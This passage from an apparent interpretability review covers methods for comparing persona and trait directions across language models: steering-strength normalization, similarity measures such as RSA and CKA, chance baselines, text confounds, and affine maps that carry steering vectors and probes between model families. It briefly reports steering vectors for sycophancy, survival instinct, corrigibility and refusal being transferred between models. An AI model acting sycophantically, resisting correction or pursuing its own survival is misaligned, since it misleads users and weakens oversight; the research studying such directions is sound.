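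Shuffling tests whether the models correspond at all, but the highest score can still overstate how similar they are. Testing on new traits gives a fair estimate for the chosen layers, though it may understate the best available match because a small set of traits can lead to a poor choice of layers.

Choosing each model's best steering or separation layer does not cause this inflation, as long as researchers choose without looking at the similarity between models. If they try several selection rules and report whichever gives the highest similarity, the result is inflated again.

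### Making steering strengths comparable

Unlike cosine similarity, the effect of steering depends on vector length. It also depends partly on the size of the model's own activations, so adding vectors of equal length to two models can have different effects. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average activation norms (lengths) of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model at the layers it steered. A vector of length 10 would be 0.6% of the average norm in Qwen, 1.3% in Gemma and 29% in Llama. A much larger effect in Llama would therefore be weak evidence about how the models represent the trait.

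Wu and colleagues showed how failing to match layers and activation scales can create a false finding. When they used raw coefficients, a fixed layer and one particular measure of success, steering appeared to become more effective as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the norms of the raw vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation norm, with no consistent relation to model size. When the researchers scaled the vectors and chose layers and steering strengths using separate concepts, they found no significant trend, although they could not rule out a moderate one.

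The usual correction is the steering formula that Moskvoretskii and colleagues use, which multiplies the unit-length direction by the layer's average activation norm $\mu_\ell$ and a coefficient $c$. With $c=0.1$, the added vector is one tenth as long as a typical activation in either model. The researchers used this formula instead of Chen and colleagues' raw coefficient because activation norms changed substantially during pre-training. They measured $\mu_\ell$ in the model they were steering, not the model that supplied the direction.

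Researchers also need to measure the norm on comparable tokens. In the Qwen model from *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the average norm was 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the generated text. A vector of length 1,000 is therefore 63% of the prompt average but about 119% of the generated-text average. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by scaling the added vector to each token's own norm.

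Even with this correction, the same $c$ may not represent the same amount of a trait across models. In the model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations had average norms of 244 to 391, while the emotion directions had lengths of 33 to 59. Adding a full activation norm would have caused a change about seven times as large as the natural difference between emotional and neutral inputs. If that difference were a larger share of the norm in another model, the same $c$ would add less of the emotion there.

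Steering vectors of the same size relative to the activations can disrupt a model's output by different amounts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its coefficients by the activation norm, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24 of a two-billion-parameter model. The same coefficients therefore added a vector about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, where the output became incoherent.

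### Matching by side effect

A stricter approach is to adjust the strength until steering disturbs each model's ordinary predictions by the same amount. Sadeghi and Becker measured this disturbance on neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

$N$ is the set of sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_{\text{steered}}$ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Researchers set a target for $K$, find the coefficient that reaches it, and measure how much the trait has changed.

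Suppose $c=0.1$ produces a $K$ of 0.02 in one model and 0.10 in another. For small changes, $K$ grows roughly with the square of $c$, so reducing the second model's $K$ to 0.02 would require $c\approx0.1/\sqrt{5}\approx0.045$. Norm scaling alone would have given the second model more than twice this strength.

Sadeghi and Becker set a separate target for each model and concept, so their method makes directions comparable within a model. Comparing the size of steering effects between models would require a common target. They also warn that equal disturbance on neutral text may not mean equal disturbance on the task of interest. A direction that makes a chatbot insulting might barely change its predictions on an encyclopedia article.

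The choice of side effect can change the result considerably. When Izawa and colleagues strengthened persona vectors, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even after the models' answers had become incoherent. Two models matched on MMLU could therefore count as equally disturbed when only one still writes readable answers. Izawa and colleagues instead plotted trait scores against coherence over a range of strengths, which shows how strongly steering can bring out a trait while the text still makes sense.

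## Comparing how traits relate to one another inside each model

After choosing a layer in each model and extracting the same traits from both, researchers can compare how the traits relate to one another in each model without needing shared coordinates. The standard method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which originated in neuroscience. Language models from different families score very highly on it, but a high score has several possible explanations, some of which have little to do with character.

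### Representational similarity analysis

RSA starts from a similarity matrix for each model, the table of cosines between all pairs of trait directions. In one such matrix, Feng and colleagues found a cosine of 0.751 between calm and dependable and 0.635 between outgoing and careless. They attribute these values to stereotypes in the training text. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a cosine of only 0.036 between extraversion and conscientiousness, although carelessness is roughly the low end of conscientiousness. The two studies extracted their directions differently, so this contrast reveals nothing about the models. A fair comparison needs the same procedure throughout:

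1. Extract a direction for each of $n$ traits from each model.
2. Compute the cosine between every pair of directions within each model, which gives $n(n-1)/2$ values per model.
3. List the values in the same order for both models.
4. Correlate the two lists.

Written as a formula, with $v_i^A$ for the direction of trait $i$ in model A,

$$S^A_{ij}=\cos(v^A_i,v^A_j),\qquad \mathrm{RSA}(A,B)=\rho\big(\{S^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\{S^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big).$$

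Here $\rho$ is usually the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the values. Four traits give six pairs:

| Pair | Cosine in A | Cosine in B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind–warm | 0.8 | 0.7 | 6 | 6 |
| kind–rude | −0.6 | −0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| kind–formal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| warm–rude | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| warm–formal | −0.1 | 0.0 | 4 | 4 |
| rude–formal | −0.3 | −0.2 | 3 | 3 |

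The ranks differ only for kind–rude and warm–rude, by one place each. With $m=6$ pairs and rank differences $d$,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{6\times 35}\approx 0.94.$$

This score uses only the ranks of the cosines, not their sizes. If every cosine in model B were half as large, the score would still be 0.94. A Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and gives 0.99 here. It also wouldn't change if all of a model's cosines were multiplied by the same positive number or had the same constant added to them.

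The score also depends slightly on how researchers name the traits. Replacing "rude" with its opposite, "polite", reverses the sign of three cosines in each model and lowers the correlation to 0.93.

### CKA and nearest-neighbor overlap

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products instead of ranked cosines. Let $K^A$ be the table of dot products between model A's trait directions, including each direction's product with itself. Subtracting the average direction from all of them turns this table into $\tilde K^A = HK^AH$, where $H=I-\frac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. Then

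$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K^A_{ij}\tilde K^B_{ij}}{\|\tilde K^A\|_F\,\|\tilde K^B\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ignores the average direction and the overall scale. Long vectors and the few axes along which the traits differ most have the greatest influence on it, so it can miss disagreement about finer distinctions.

Nearest-neighbor overlap checks whether each trait has the same closest companions in both models. If $\mathcal N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ traits closest to trait $i$ in model A, then

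$$\mathrm{overlap}(A,B)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|\mathcal N_k^A(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

This measure ignores the order of the neighbors, their distances and everything outside the neighborhood. Unless $k$ is large, the score is the same whether a model places cruelty opposite kindness or at right angles to it.

The three measures also have very different chance levels. The table below gives each measure's score on the four-trait example, where all directions have equal length, and its average score over all 24 ways of assigning the trait names to model B's directions.

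| Measure | Score | Average over all 24 labelings |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.94 | 0 |
| CKA | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap, $k=1$ | 1.00 | 0.33 |

CKA has a high chance level because it includes each direction's product with itself. Gröger and colleagues show that this chance level rises with the ratio of the model's width to the number of items. Trait studies have few items and thousands of coordinates, which is close to the worst case. For example, if 20 random directions are drawn in each of two models of width 4,096, the directions within each model are nearly at right angles. Both tables are therefore close to the identity matrix, and CKA is about 0.995 even though the two sets of directions are unrelated. RSA avoids this problem by leaving out the self-products.

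Gröger and colleagues give the chance level of nearest-neighbor overlap as $k/(n-1)$. That is 26% for 20 traits with $k=5$ but 1% for 1,000 traits with $k=10$, so the measure suits large sets of traits better.

### Null baselines and dependent entries

In a similarity matrix for $n$ traits, each trait contributes to $n-1$ of the cosines, so the cosines are not independent. If a researcher measures the sycophancy direction badly, for example, every cosine that involves sycophancy changes. Ordinary significance tests assume independence and therefore give p-values that are much too small.

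In the four-trait example, treating the six pairwise values as independent gives a p-value of 0.008, because six of their 720 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.94. Shuffling the trait labels, as in the search over layers, avoids this error because it moves whole rows and columns of one matrix together. Two of the 24 labelings reach 0.94, so the p-value is 0.083, ten times larger. One is the original labeling and the other exchanges "kind" and "warm" in model B, so the score can't establish which of B's directions corresponds to A's kindness.

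For this reason, Jeong, who compared 21 emotions and so had 210 cosines per model, does not report a p-value in the text. But a figure in the same paper shows one of $7.7\times10^{-51}$.

Gröger and colleagues use shuffled labels to calibrate any similarity score $s$. They find a threshold $\tau$ that few shuffled scores exceed, set scores below it to 0 and rescale the rest:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\Big(0,\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\Big).$$

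A raw score of 0.8 with a threshold of 0.6 becomes 0.5, and a perfect match remains 1.

Any two models that separate pleasant traits from unpleasant ones will beat a shuffled-label baseline, even if their trait representations have nothing else in common. A stricter test would shuffle labels only within each group, so that "kind" could swap with "warm" but not with "cruel". This baseline would preserve the split between pleasant and unpleasant traits, so only similarity in finer distinctions could exceed it. Random directions are a weaker baseline than either kind of shuffling because they lack the clusters and opposites that any set of trait directions has.

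### High agreement across model families

The largest comparison of this kind uses the 1,036 pairs of opposites in Feature Stories. Scherbakov and colleagues computed all 536,130 cosines between the pairs' directions within each of three models, the chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, at matched fractional depths. The models' cosine matrices agreed strongly throughout the middle third of the layers.

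A correlation over the whole matrix could hide individual concepts on which the models differ, so the researchers also correlated each concept's profile (its cosines with the other 1,035 concepts) between models. The median correlation was 0.987, and 90% of concepts scored above about 0.967. "Setting boundaries" and "active listening" exceeded 0.994. The lowest scores were for procedural concepts, such as giving an exact closed-form solution (0.868) and working backward from a goal (0.896). The directions of these two concepts were also among those that changed most with prompt format, so the models may differ less on them than the scores suggest.

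Most of this agreement could come from a few broad distinctions. In Qwen3-8B, six axes account for 64% of the variation among the 1,036 directions. The largest runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and others concern order, authenticity and admitting uncertainty. The same six axes appear in the same order in the other two models, and the concepts' positions on them correlate at 0.93 to 0.99. Two models that matched on these axes but differed on everything else could still have very similar profiles. Removing the six axes from every direction and repeating the comparison would show how much agreement remains beyond these broad distinctions.

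Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that one of the three models can stand in for the others on broad questions about how concepts cluster, but their results show that this doesn't hold for the words associated with each direction. They passed each direction through the model's output matrix, which converts a residual stream vector into a score for every token, and listed the 20 words the direction promoted most. Between models, the lists for the same concept had an average overlap of 0.028 (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two lists). Two lists with one word in common would score 0.026.

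This overlap is well above the chance level of 0.001. Different tokenizers and languages account for part of the mismatch. For the concept of instant gratification, Qwen's list included "fast" and "hurry", while Gemma's included "cepat", Indonesian for "fast". But restricting the comparison to English words with matching stems raised the overlap only to 0.055. Concepts with more similar profiles did not have more similar word lists.

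Jeong's comparison covers more models but far fewer concepts. It includes the base and chat versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong ran the same passages through every model and compared the resulting 21-by-21 matrices. For the chat versions of five models (Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), the ten pairwise correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.83. The two Llama models had the highest correlation, although one is 2.7 times the size of the other. Without a noise ceiling, it isn't clear whether the lowest correlation, between Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, reflects a real difference or an imprecise measurement.

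### The anisotropic exception

The sixth model, Gemma-3 1B, did not fit the pattern. Its base version correlated at about 0.20 with every other model, including its own chat version. Jeong attributes this to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in nearly the same direction. Jeong measured anisotropy by averaging the cosine similarities between activations for 20 unrelated neutral sentences. The average was 0.997 for the Gemma base model and between roughly 0.49 and 0.85 for the other five families, which Jeong calls mature.

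At Gemma's cosine of 0.997, the vector between two activations of equal length is only about 8% as long as the activations. At Mistral's 0.49, it is about as long as they are. An error of the same size relative to the activations would therefore be about 13 times as large relative to the difference in Gemma as in Mistral. Trait and emotion directions are built from such differences, so errors that hardly matter in Mistral could distort them badly in Gemma.

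Jeong concludes that the 0.20 reflects noise and does not show that Gemma represents emotions differently, but noise may not fully explain it. Independent random errors in Gemma's 1,152 coordinates would give cosines clustered around −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The actual standard deviation was 0.333, the largest of any model. This suggests that a few directions dominate Gemma's emotion vectors, possibly because of an incidental feature such as the last word of each passage. Extracting the emotion vectors twice, from separate passages, would help settle this. If the base model's two matrices agreed, its low correlation with other models would reflect something reproducible.

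Anisotropy is also an imperfect warning sign. Jeong suggests distrusting comparisons when it exceeds about 0.95, but Gemma's chat version, at 0.982, still correlates at 0.53 to 0.63 with the mature chat models. Only one family in the study is highly anisotropic, so the effect of anisotropy is hard to separate from the effects of small model size and numerical problems at 16-bit precision.

Correcting each matrix by subtracting a baseline and dividing by its spread doesn't change a Spearman correlation, because the ranks stay the same. Jeong shows that it doesn't change a Pearson correlation either. A useful correction has to change the vectors before the cosines are computed, for example by removing the directions that dominate the activations.

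### What shared text and word choice can explain

In both studies, all the models read the same text. This alone could produce similar matrices, even in models that understand nothing. Suppose a model merely adds up a fixed random vector $e_w$ for each word $w$ it reads. Its direction for concept $i$ would be

$$v_i=\sum_w \Delta_{iw}\,e_w,$$

where $\Delta_{iw}$ is how much more often the word appears in stories on one side of the pair than on the other. The random vectors are nearly at right angles, so $\cos(v_i,v_j)$ would be close to $\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)$, with a typical error of about 0.016 at width 4,096. A second model with different random vectors would have almost the same matrix. Both would simply reproduce the similarities in word counts.

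A similar effect occurs in image networks. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) scrambled two networks with random noise and compared their first layers. The CKA between them was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on other images. Images with similar raw pixels still had similar representations after passing through a scrambled layer.

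The Feature Stories texts could easily produce such an effect. Scherbakov and colleagues built a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases in the English stories. For the median concept, it separated the two sides with an AUROC of 0.986, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing 107 common function words reduced this only to 0.984. The word "sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 stories in which someone admits a mistake and in none of those in which someone hides one. Some pairs were harder to tell apart by words alone, such as egoism and altruism, which had an AUROC of 0.719.

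The researchers responded with a masking test. For ten concepts, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" or "place" and extracted the directions again from Qwen3-8B. Eight of the new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The exceptions were universalism (0.91) and a push toward utilitarian choices (0.78). Masking 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or higher.

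So for most of these concepts, the direction does not depend on a few obvious words. But stories can differ in hundreds of less obvious words, and masking 60 may leave enough of them to separate the two sides. Rerunning the word-count classifier on the masked stories would test this. The masking test also used only one model, so it cannot show how much of the agreement between models would remain after masking.

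A more direct control would build a similarity matrix from the word counts themselves and remove its influence from both models' matrices. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the models, and $r_{AW}$ and $r_{BW}$ are their correlations with the word-count matrix, the partial correlation is

$$r_{AB\cdot W}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AW}\,r_{BW}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AW}^2)(1-r_{BW}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the models correlate at 0.98. If each correlates at 0.70 with the word counts, the partial correlation is 0.96, so the word counts explain little of the agreement. If each correlates at 0.98 with the word counts, the partial correlation falls to 0.49.

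Cui and colleagues provide a template for this control by regressing the similarities among the inputs out of each model's matrix and comparing what remains. In their example, this lowered the score for the scrambled networks to 0.43 and that for the trained pair to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher, as expected. In a larger test, the correction helped CKA distinguish related networks from random ones in early layers, but neither corrected nor uncorrected CKA could distinguish them in the deepest layers.

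Regression also cannot fix problems caused by symmetries among the inputs. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) considers inputs that can be swapped without changing their similarities to one another. Two representations that differ only by such a swap can have different similarity matrices. Regression subtracts the same quantity from both matrices, so the difference remains.

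Feature Stories includes the stories needed for other missing controls. Researchers could use the Qwen-written stories for one model and the DeepSeek-written stories for the other, or English stories for one and Mandarin stories for the other. If the matrices still agreed, specific wording would be a less plausible explanation for the agreement. Researchers could also give the same stories to untrained networks with the same architectures.

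The result for untrained networks depends on the measure, which makes it hard to predict. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) standardized each model's activations, fitted a rotation, and then compared the directions between pairs of inputs. Untrained networks showed almost no agreement by this measure, unlike the scrambled networks under CKA.

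A drop in similarity after removing word counts would need careful interpretation, because the control would remove some real knowledge of the trait along with the artifact. Cruel people use different words from kind people, and a model that recognizes cruelty should respond to those words.

### What ordinary trait meanings can explain

Even without shared text, two models could agree because both have learned what trait words mean. People expect a kind person to be warm and a cruel one to be cold, and training text contains many such associations. Comparing the models' matrices with one built from human judgments can help estimate how much of the agreement these associations explain.

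*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* built a matrix of similarities between personality scales, such as "cowardly" to "brave", from a website where 3.4 million raters had scored fictional characters. Two scales are similar in this matrix if the same characters score high on both. The paper then extracted directions for 385 of these scales from Qwen2.5-7B and compared the matrix of similarities between them with the human one. The Pearson correlation was 0.765, while shuffled labels gave values around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Matrices built from random halves of the raters correlated at 0.998, so noise in the human data hardly limits the result.

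When the researchers dropped all comparisons within groups of near-synonymous scales, the correlation was still 0.708, so synonyms alone do not explain the agreement. Removing the largest axis of variation from the model's directions reduced the correlation to 0.61. Scales with a clear meaning for personality, such as "empath" to "psychopath" (0.923), matched best. "Coke" to "Pepsi", which has little to do with personality, reached only 0.096.

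The 0.765 probably overstates the match, because the human ratings also influenced the extraction. The researchers obtained clear examples of a trait by asking the model to play characters people had rated as extreme on it. Characters rated as cruel are often rated as cold too, so the same characters could supply the text for both traits. On the 220 scales that worked without character names, the correlation was 0.635 with the trait description alone and 0.775 with names added.

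Ordinary meanings can therefore account for a good deal of the agreement between models. If two models each correlated at 0.765 with the human matrix and shared nothing else, they would correlate with each other at about $0.765^2\approx0.59$. If each correlated with it at 0.635, the result would be 0.40. Jeong's correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 are higher, but the comparison is rough because the traits, models and methods differ. Some of the gap could come from shared passages and from associations in the training text that ratings of fictional characters don't capture.

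Agreement about meaning is a real similarity between models, not an artifact of word counts. It is evidence that two models organize the concepts of warmth, honesty and cruelty in similar ways, but not that they have similar characters, because a similarity matrix doesn't record how warm or honest either model is. A warm model and a cold one could have identical matrices, and Jeong reports a high correlation between two models that respond very differently to pressure from users.

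Differences from the common pattern may be more informative about personas than the pattern itself. For example, sycophancy might lie closer to warmth in one model than in other models or in people's judgments. Researchers could look for such cases by removing the human matrix from each model's matrix, in the same way as the word counts, and then checking whether the remaining differences reappear in a second sample of text.

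### Whether language models converge in general

High agreement on traits might also reflect a broader similarity between models' representations. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. If so, trait matrices should be similar across models, and that similarity would reveal little about character in particular.

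The evidence for this hypothesis weakened when Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance. The apparent rise in similarity with model size largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA. Vision and language models still shared more nearest neighbors than chance would predict, but the distances to those neighbors did not match. According to Shang and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues found in another 2026 paper that the evidence weakens substantially in larger tests, and they rejected the idea of a single shared model of reality.

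Shang and colleagues defend a version of the hypothesis that concerns directions instead of positions. They compared the vector from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, across 44 vision and language models. Between language models, these vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 after a rotation, whereas the concepts' positions had a cosine of only 0.36. Part of this contrast comes from the method, which adds each model's average activation back before comparing positions, while the average cancels when one position is subtracted from another. The result is still relevant because a trait direction is also a difference between two averages. However, the concepts were everyday categories, and traits may behave differently.

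In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models on sentences from the web and found strong agreement only at a coarse scale. RSA averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but fell to about 0.10 when they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's closest 0.5%. Some of this drop may be statistical, since small errors easily reorder pairs that are all about equally close. The finding does not contradict that of Gröger and colleagues, because they asked whether agreement grows with model size, while Wu and Khosla asked how much agreement there is at each scale.

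Their method for finding the source of the agreement would also work for traits. They compared one model's distances between intact sentences with another model's distances between intact and altered ones. If an alteration lowers the correlation, the agreement depended on whatever it changed. Of the changes they tested, altering logical scope, such as what a "not" applies to, lowered the correlation most. A version for traits could change the trait in a story while keeping most of its words, such as by having a character refuse to apologize instead of apologizing. If the correlation barely fell, the agreement between models would probably depend on vocabulary.

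The difference between coarse and fine agreement matters because the most interesting distinctions in persona research are often fine ones. For example, sycophancy is easy to separate from cruelty but harder to separate from warmth, politeness or tact. A matrix of 20 contrasting traits mainly tests the easy distinctions. Feature Stories could also test the hard ones, because its 1,036 concepts include many that are closely related, and the chance level for nearest-neighbor overlap with $k=10$ would be only about 1%.

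## Carrying a direction from one model to another with a fitted map

Two models can have almost the same similarity matrix even though their trait directions affect output differently. To test for this, researchers can take a direction from one model, convert it into the other model's coordinates and see whether it has the same effect there. The conversion uses a fitted map, a function that predicts one model's activations from the other's on the same text. This function is usually affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset. If model A's sycophancy direction makes model B more sycophantic after conversion, the models share something in how their representations of sycophancy affect output, which the cosines in a similarity matrix can't show.

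### Fitting the map

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same text, usually neutral text unrelated to the trait.
2. Pair each activation in model A with one from the same point in the text in model B.
3. Fit a map that predicts B's activations from A's.
4. Send A's direction through the map.
5. Steer or probe B with the result, and compare it with B's own direction.

Pairing activations is easy when two models share a tokenizer, because every token has a counterpart, but models from different families split text differently. Sadeghi and Becker, who compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, avoided the problem by using only the last token of each text, by which point every model has read the same words. Their texts were 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half. Persona directions usually average over all the tokens of a response,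 so a map for personas might work better if it also included tokens from the middle of a text, paired at the ends of words.

The most common map is a ridge regression. It chooses a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ to minimize

$$\sum_x \|h_B(x)-M h_A(x)-b\|^2+\alpha\|M\|_F^2,$$

where $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ are the two models' activations on text $x$. The second term penalizes large entries in $M$, which stops the map from fitting noise. Researchers choose the penalty $\alpha$ on text they did not use for fitting.

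An orthogonal Procrustes map allows only rotations and reflections, so it cannot stretch one direction and shrink another. If the target model is narrower than the source, the map also has to drop some dimensions.

Researchers judge the fit by $R^2$ on new text. $R^2$ is 1 if the map predicts activations perfectly, 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average activation, and negative if it does worse.

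### Why steering directions and probes need different conversions

Steering adds a displacement $\delta$ to A's activation. According to the map, the corresponding activation in B moves by

$$\big(M(h_A+\delta)+b\big)-\big(Mh_A+b\big)=M\delta .$$

The offset cancels, so a steering direction goes forward through $M$.

A probe turns an activation into a score, $w^\top h_A$. To compute A's score from B's activations, researchers need a reverse map, $h_A\approx N h_B+c$. Substituting it gives

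$$w^\top h_A\approx w^\top N h_B+w^\top c=(N^\top w)^\top h_B+\text{constant}.$$

The probe for B is therefore $N^\top w$, which is A's probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which texts score higher.

Suppose the forward map is $M=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, so the reverse map is $N=\mathrm{diag}(0.5,\,2)$. A's vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(2,\,0.5)$ as a steering direction and $(0.5,\,2)$ as a probe. These two vectors are 62 degrees apart.

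| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in A | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Score in A with (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Activation in B | (6, 0.5) | (2, 1.5) |
| Score in B with (0.5, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Score in B with (2, 0.5) | 12.25 | 4.75 |

A's probe and the correctly converted probe each give the two texts equal scores. Using the steering version as a probe gives the first text a much higher score. Steering with the converted probe is equally wrong, because adding $(0.5,\,2)$ to B's activations corresponds to adding $(0.25,\,4)$ in A, which is far from $(1,1)$.

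For a rotation, the reverse map is the transpose of the forward map, so $N^\top=M$ and the two conversions agree.

The distinction matters in real models. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma correctly, the probes kept 86 to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. When they sent the same probes forward like steering directions, the figure was between −10% and 17%. Steering directions worked better with the forward map in all twelve comparisons.

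### Early tests within model families

The first tests used models of different sizes from the same family. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) introduced a version of the fitted map that needs no text, called Emb2Emb, in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. They fitted it on 100,000 unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score each possible next token, and then applied it to steering vectors from earlier layers. They reasoned that layers add to the residual stream, so a vector added partway through can still affect the final scores.

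Emb2Emb comes closest to a test on persona traits. Lee and colleagues carried vectors for sycophancy, refusal, corrigibility (accepting changes to one's goals), survival instinct and three other behaviors between Llama 3 models. They measured how likely the target model was to choose the multiple-choice answer that showed the behavior. In most cases, the carried vector had a similar effect to the target model's own vector. But the study did not compare the carried vectors with random ones, and choosing between two given answers is a narrow test of character.

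Model stitching instead fits maps between two models' residual streams. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a forward and a reverse map together, with a penalty that encouraged each to undo the other. To check the maps, they ran the early layers of one model, converted the activations and finished the computation in the other. Switching from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B this way gave a cross-entropy loss 39% higher than the 9B model's own, so the maps lost a good deal of information.

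In their steering experiments, vectors that made a model answer in another language transferred well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and more common languages did better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Among learned features, those for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those for meaning tended to transfer either well or poorly. An average over many persona traits could hide a similar split.

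Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, suggest that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map connects their activations at some pair of layers, because both models use the same underlying features. They fitted maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B on ten million tokens. Refusal vectors carried by these maps had about the same effect as the target model's own, although the researchers tested only 15 responses at each steering strength. On multiple-choice tests of other behaviors, the effects of carried and native vectors were highly correlated for most tasks.

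Their conversion wrongly adds the map's offset to the carried vector, although the offset should cancel. This gives every carried vector a common component unrelated to its trait, so the vectors for more and less of a trait are no longer exact opposites. Steering with the offset alone would show how much this matters. The stitching study left the offset out.

Bello and colleagues left open whether transfer works between model families or between models of very different sizes. They note that a parallel study by Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results with affine maps. Success within a family is weaker evidence that transfer works between differently trained models, since models in a family share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data.

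### Probing and steering across three families

Sadeghi and Becker tested transfer between families, using the correct conversion for each role. Their steering direction was the usual difference in means, $\Delta\mu$. For probing, they adjusted it with

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ measures how much activations vary among texts with the same label. The adjustment gives less weight to directions in which texts differ for unrelated reasons. The two directions can work very differently: Gemma's unadjusted difference in means for truthfulness steered the model but was a poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.60.

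They then computed two ratios for each ordered pair of models:

$$\rho_{\text{probe}}=\frac{R_B(N^\top w_A)-0.5}{R_B(w_B)-0.5},\qquad \rho_{\text{steer}}=\frac{S_B(M\Delta\mu_A)}{S_B(\Delta\mu_B)}.$$

$R_B$ is a probe's AUROC in the target model, and $S_B$ is the steering effect there, measured with the side effect on neutral text held fixed. A ratio of 1 means the carried direction works as well as the target's own. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the carried one 0.89, then $\rho_{\text{probe}}=0.39/0.46\approx0.85$.

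| From → to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Carried probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes, while carried steering directions produced 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own directions. The percentage was higher for probing than for steering in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

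Before running the test, the researchers defined a ratio of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak sharing. By this rule, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio fell between the two thresholds. Two showed strong sharing for both probing and steering, and one showed strong sharing for probing but weak for steering. The twelve comparisons come from only three models, so a quirk of one model affects eight of them.

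The apparent advantage of probes may be partly an artifact of the AUROC scale. AUROC cannot exceed 1, and the targets' own probes already scored 0.96 to 0.98, so a carried probe could separate the classes much less widely and still lose little AUROC. When the researchers measured the separation directly, the probing ratios fell to between 0.65 and 0.79, but they were still higher than the steering ratios in nine of the twelve comparisons.

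The maps may also have caused some of the loss in steering. Their $R^2$ was 0.48 to 0.70 on new neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. Sentiment had a better average fit than truthfulness (0.32 against 0.18) and a better steering ratio (0.75 against 0.58), as expected if poor maps weaken transfer. But for truthfulness, the two pairs with the best fit had the lowest steering ratios, so $R^2$ on the concept texts can't fully predict whether a direction will transfer.

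A third concept, "unknown", separated questions that a model answered correctly at least once in six attempts from those it did not. Carried probes kept 89 to 96% of above-chance performance. Carried steering directions produced 30 to 79% as many extra "I don't know" answers to questions on which the model was wrong and uncertain. The models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, so a direction can transfer even when the concept covers different cases in each model.

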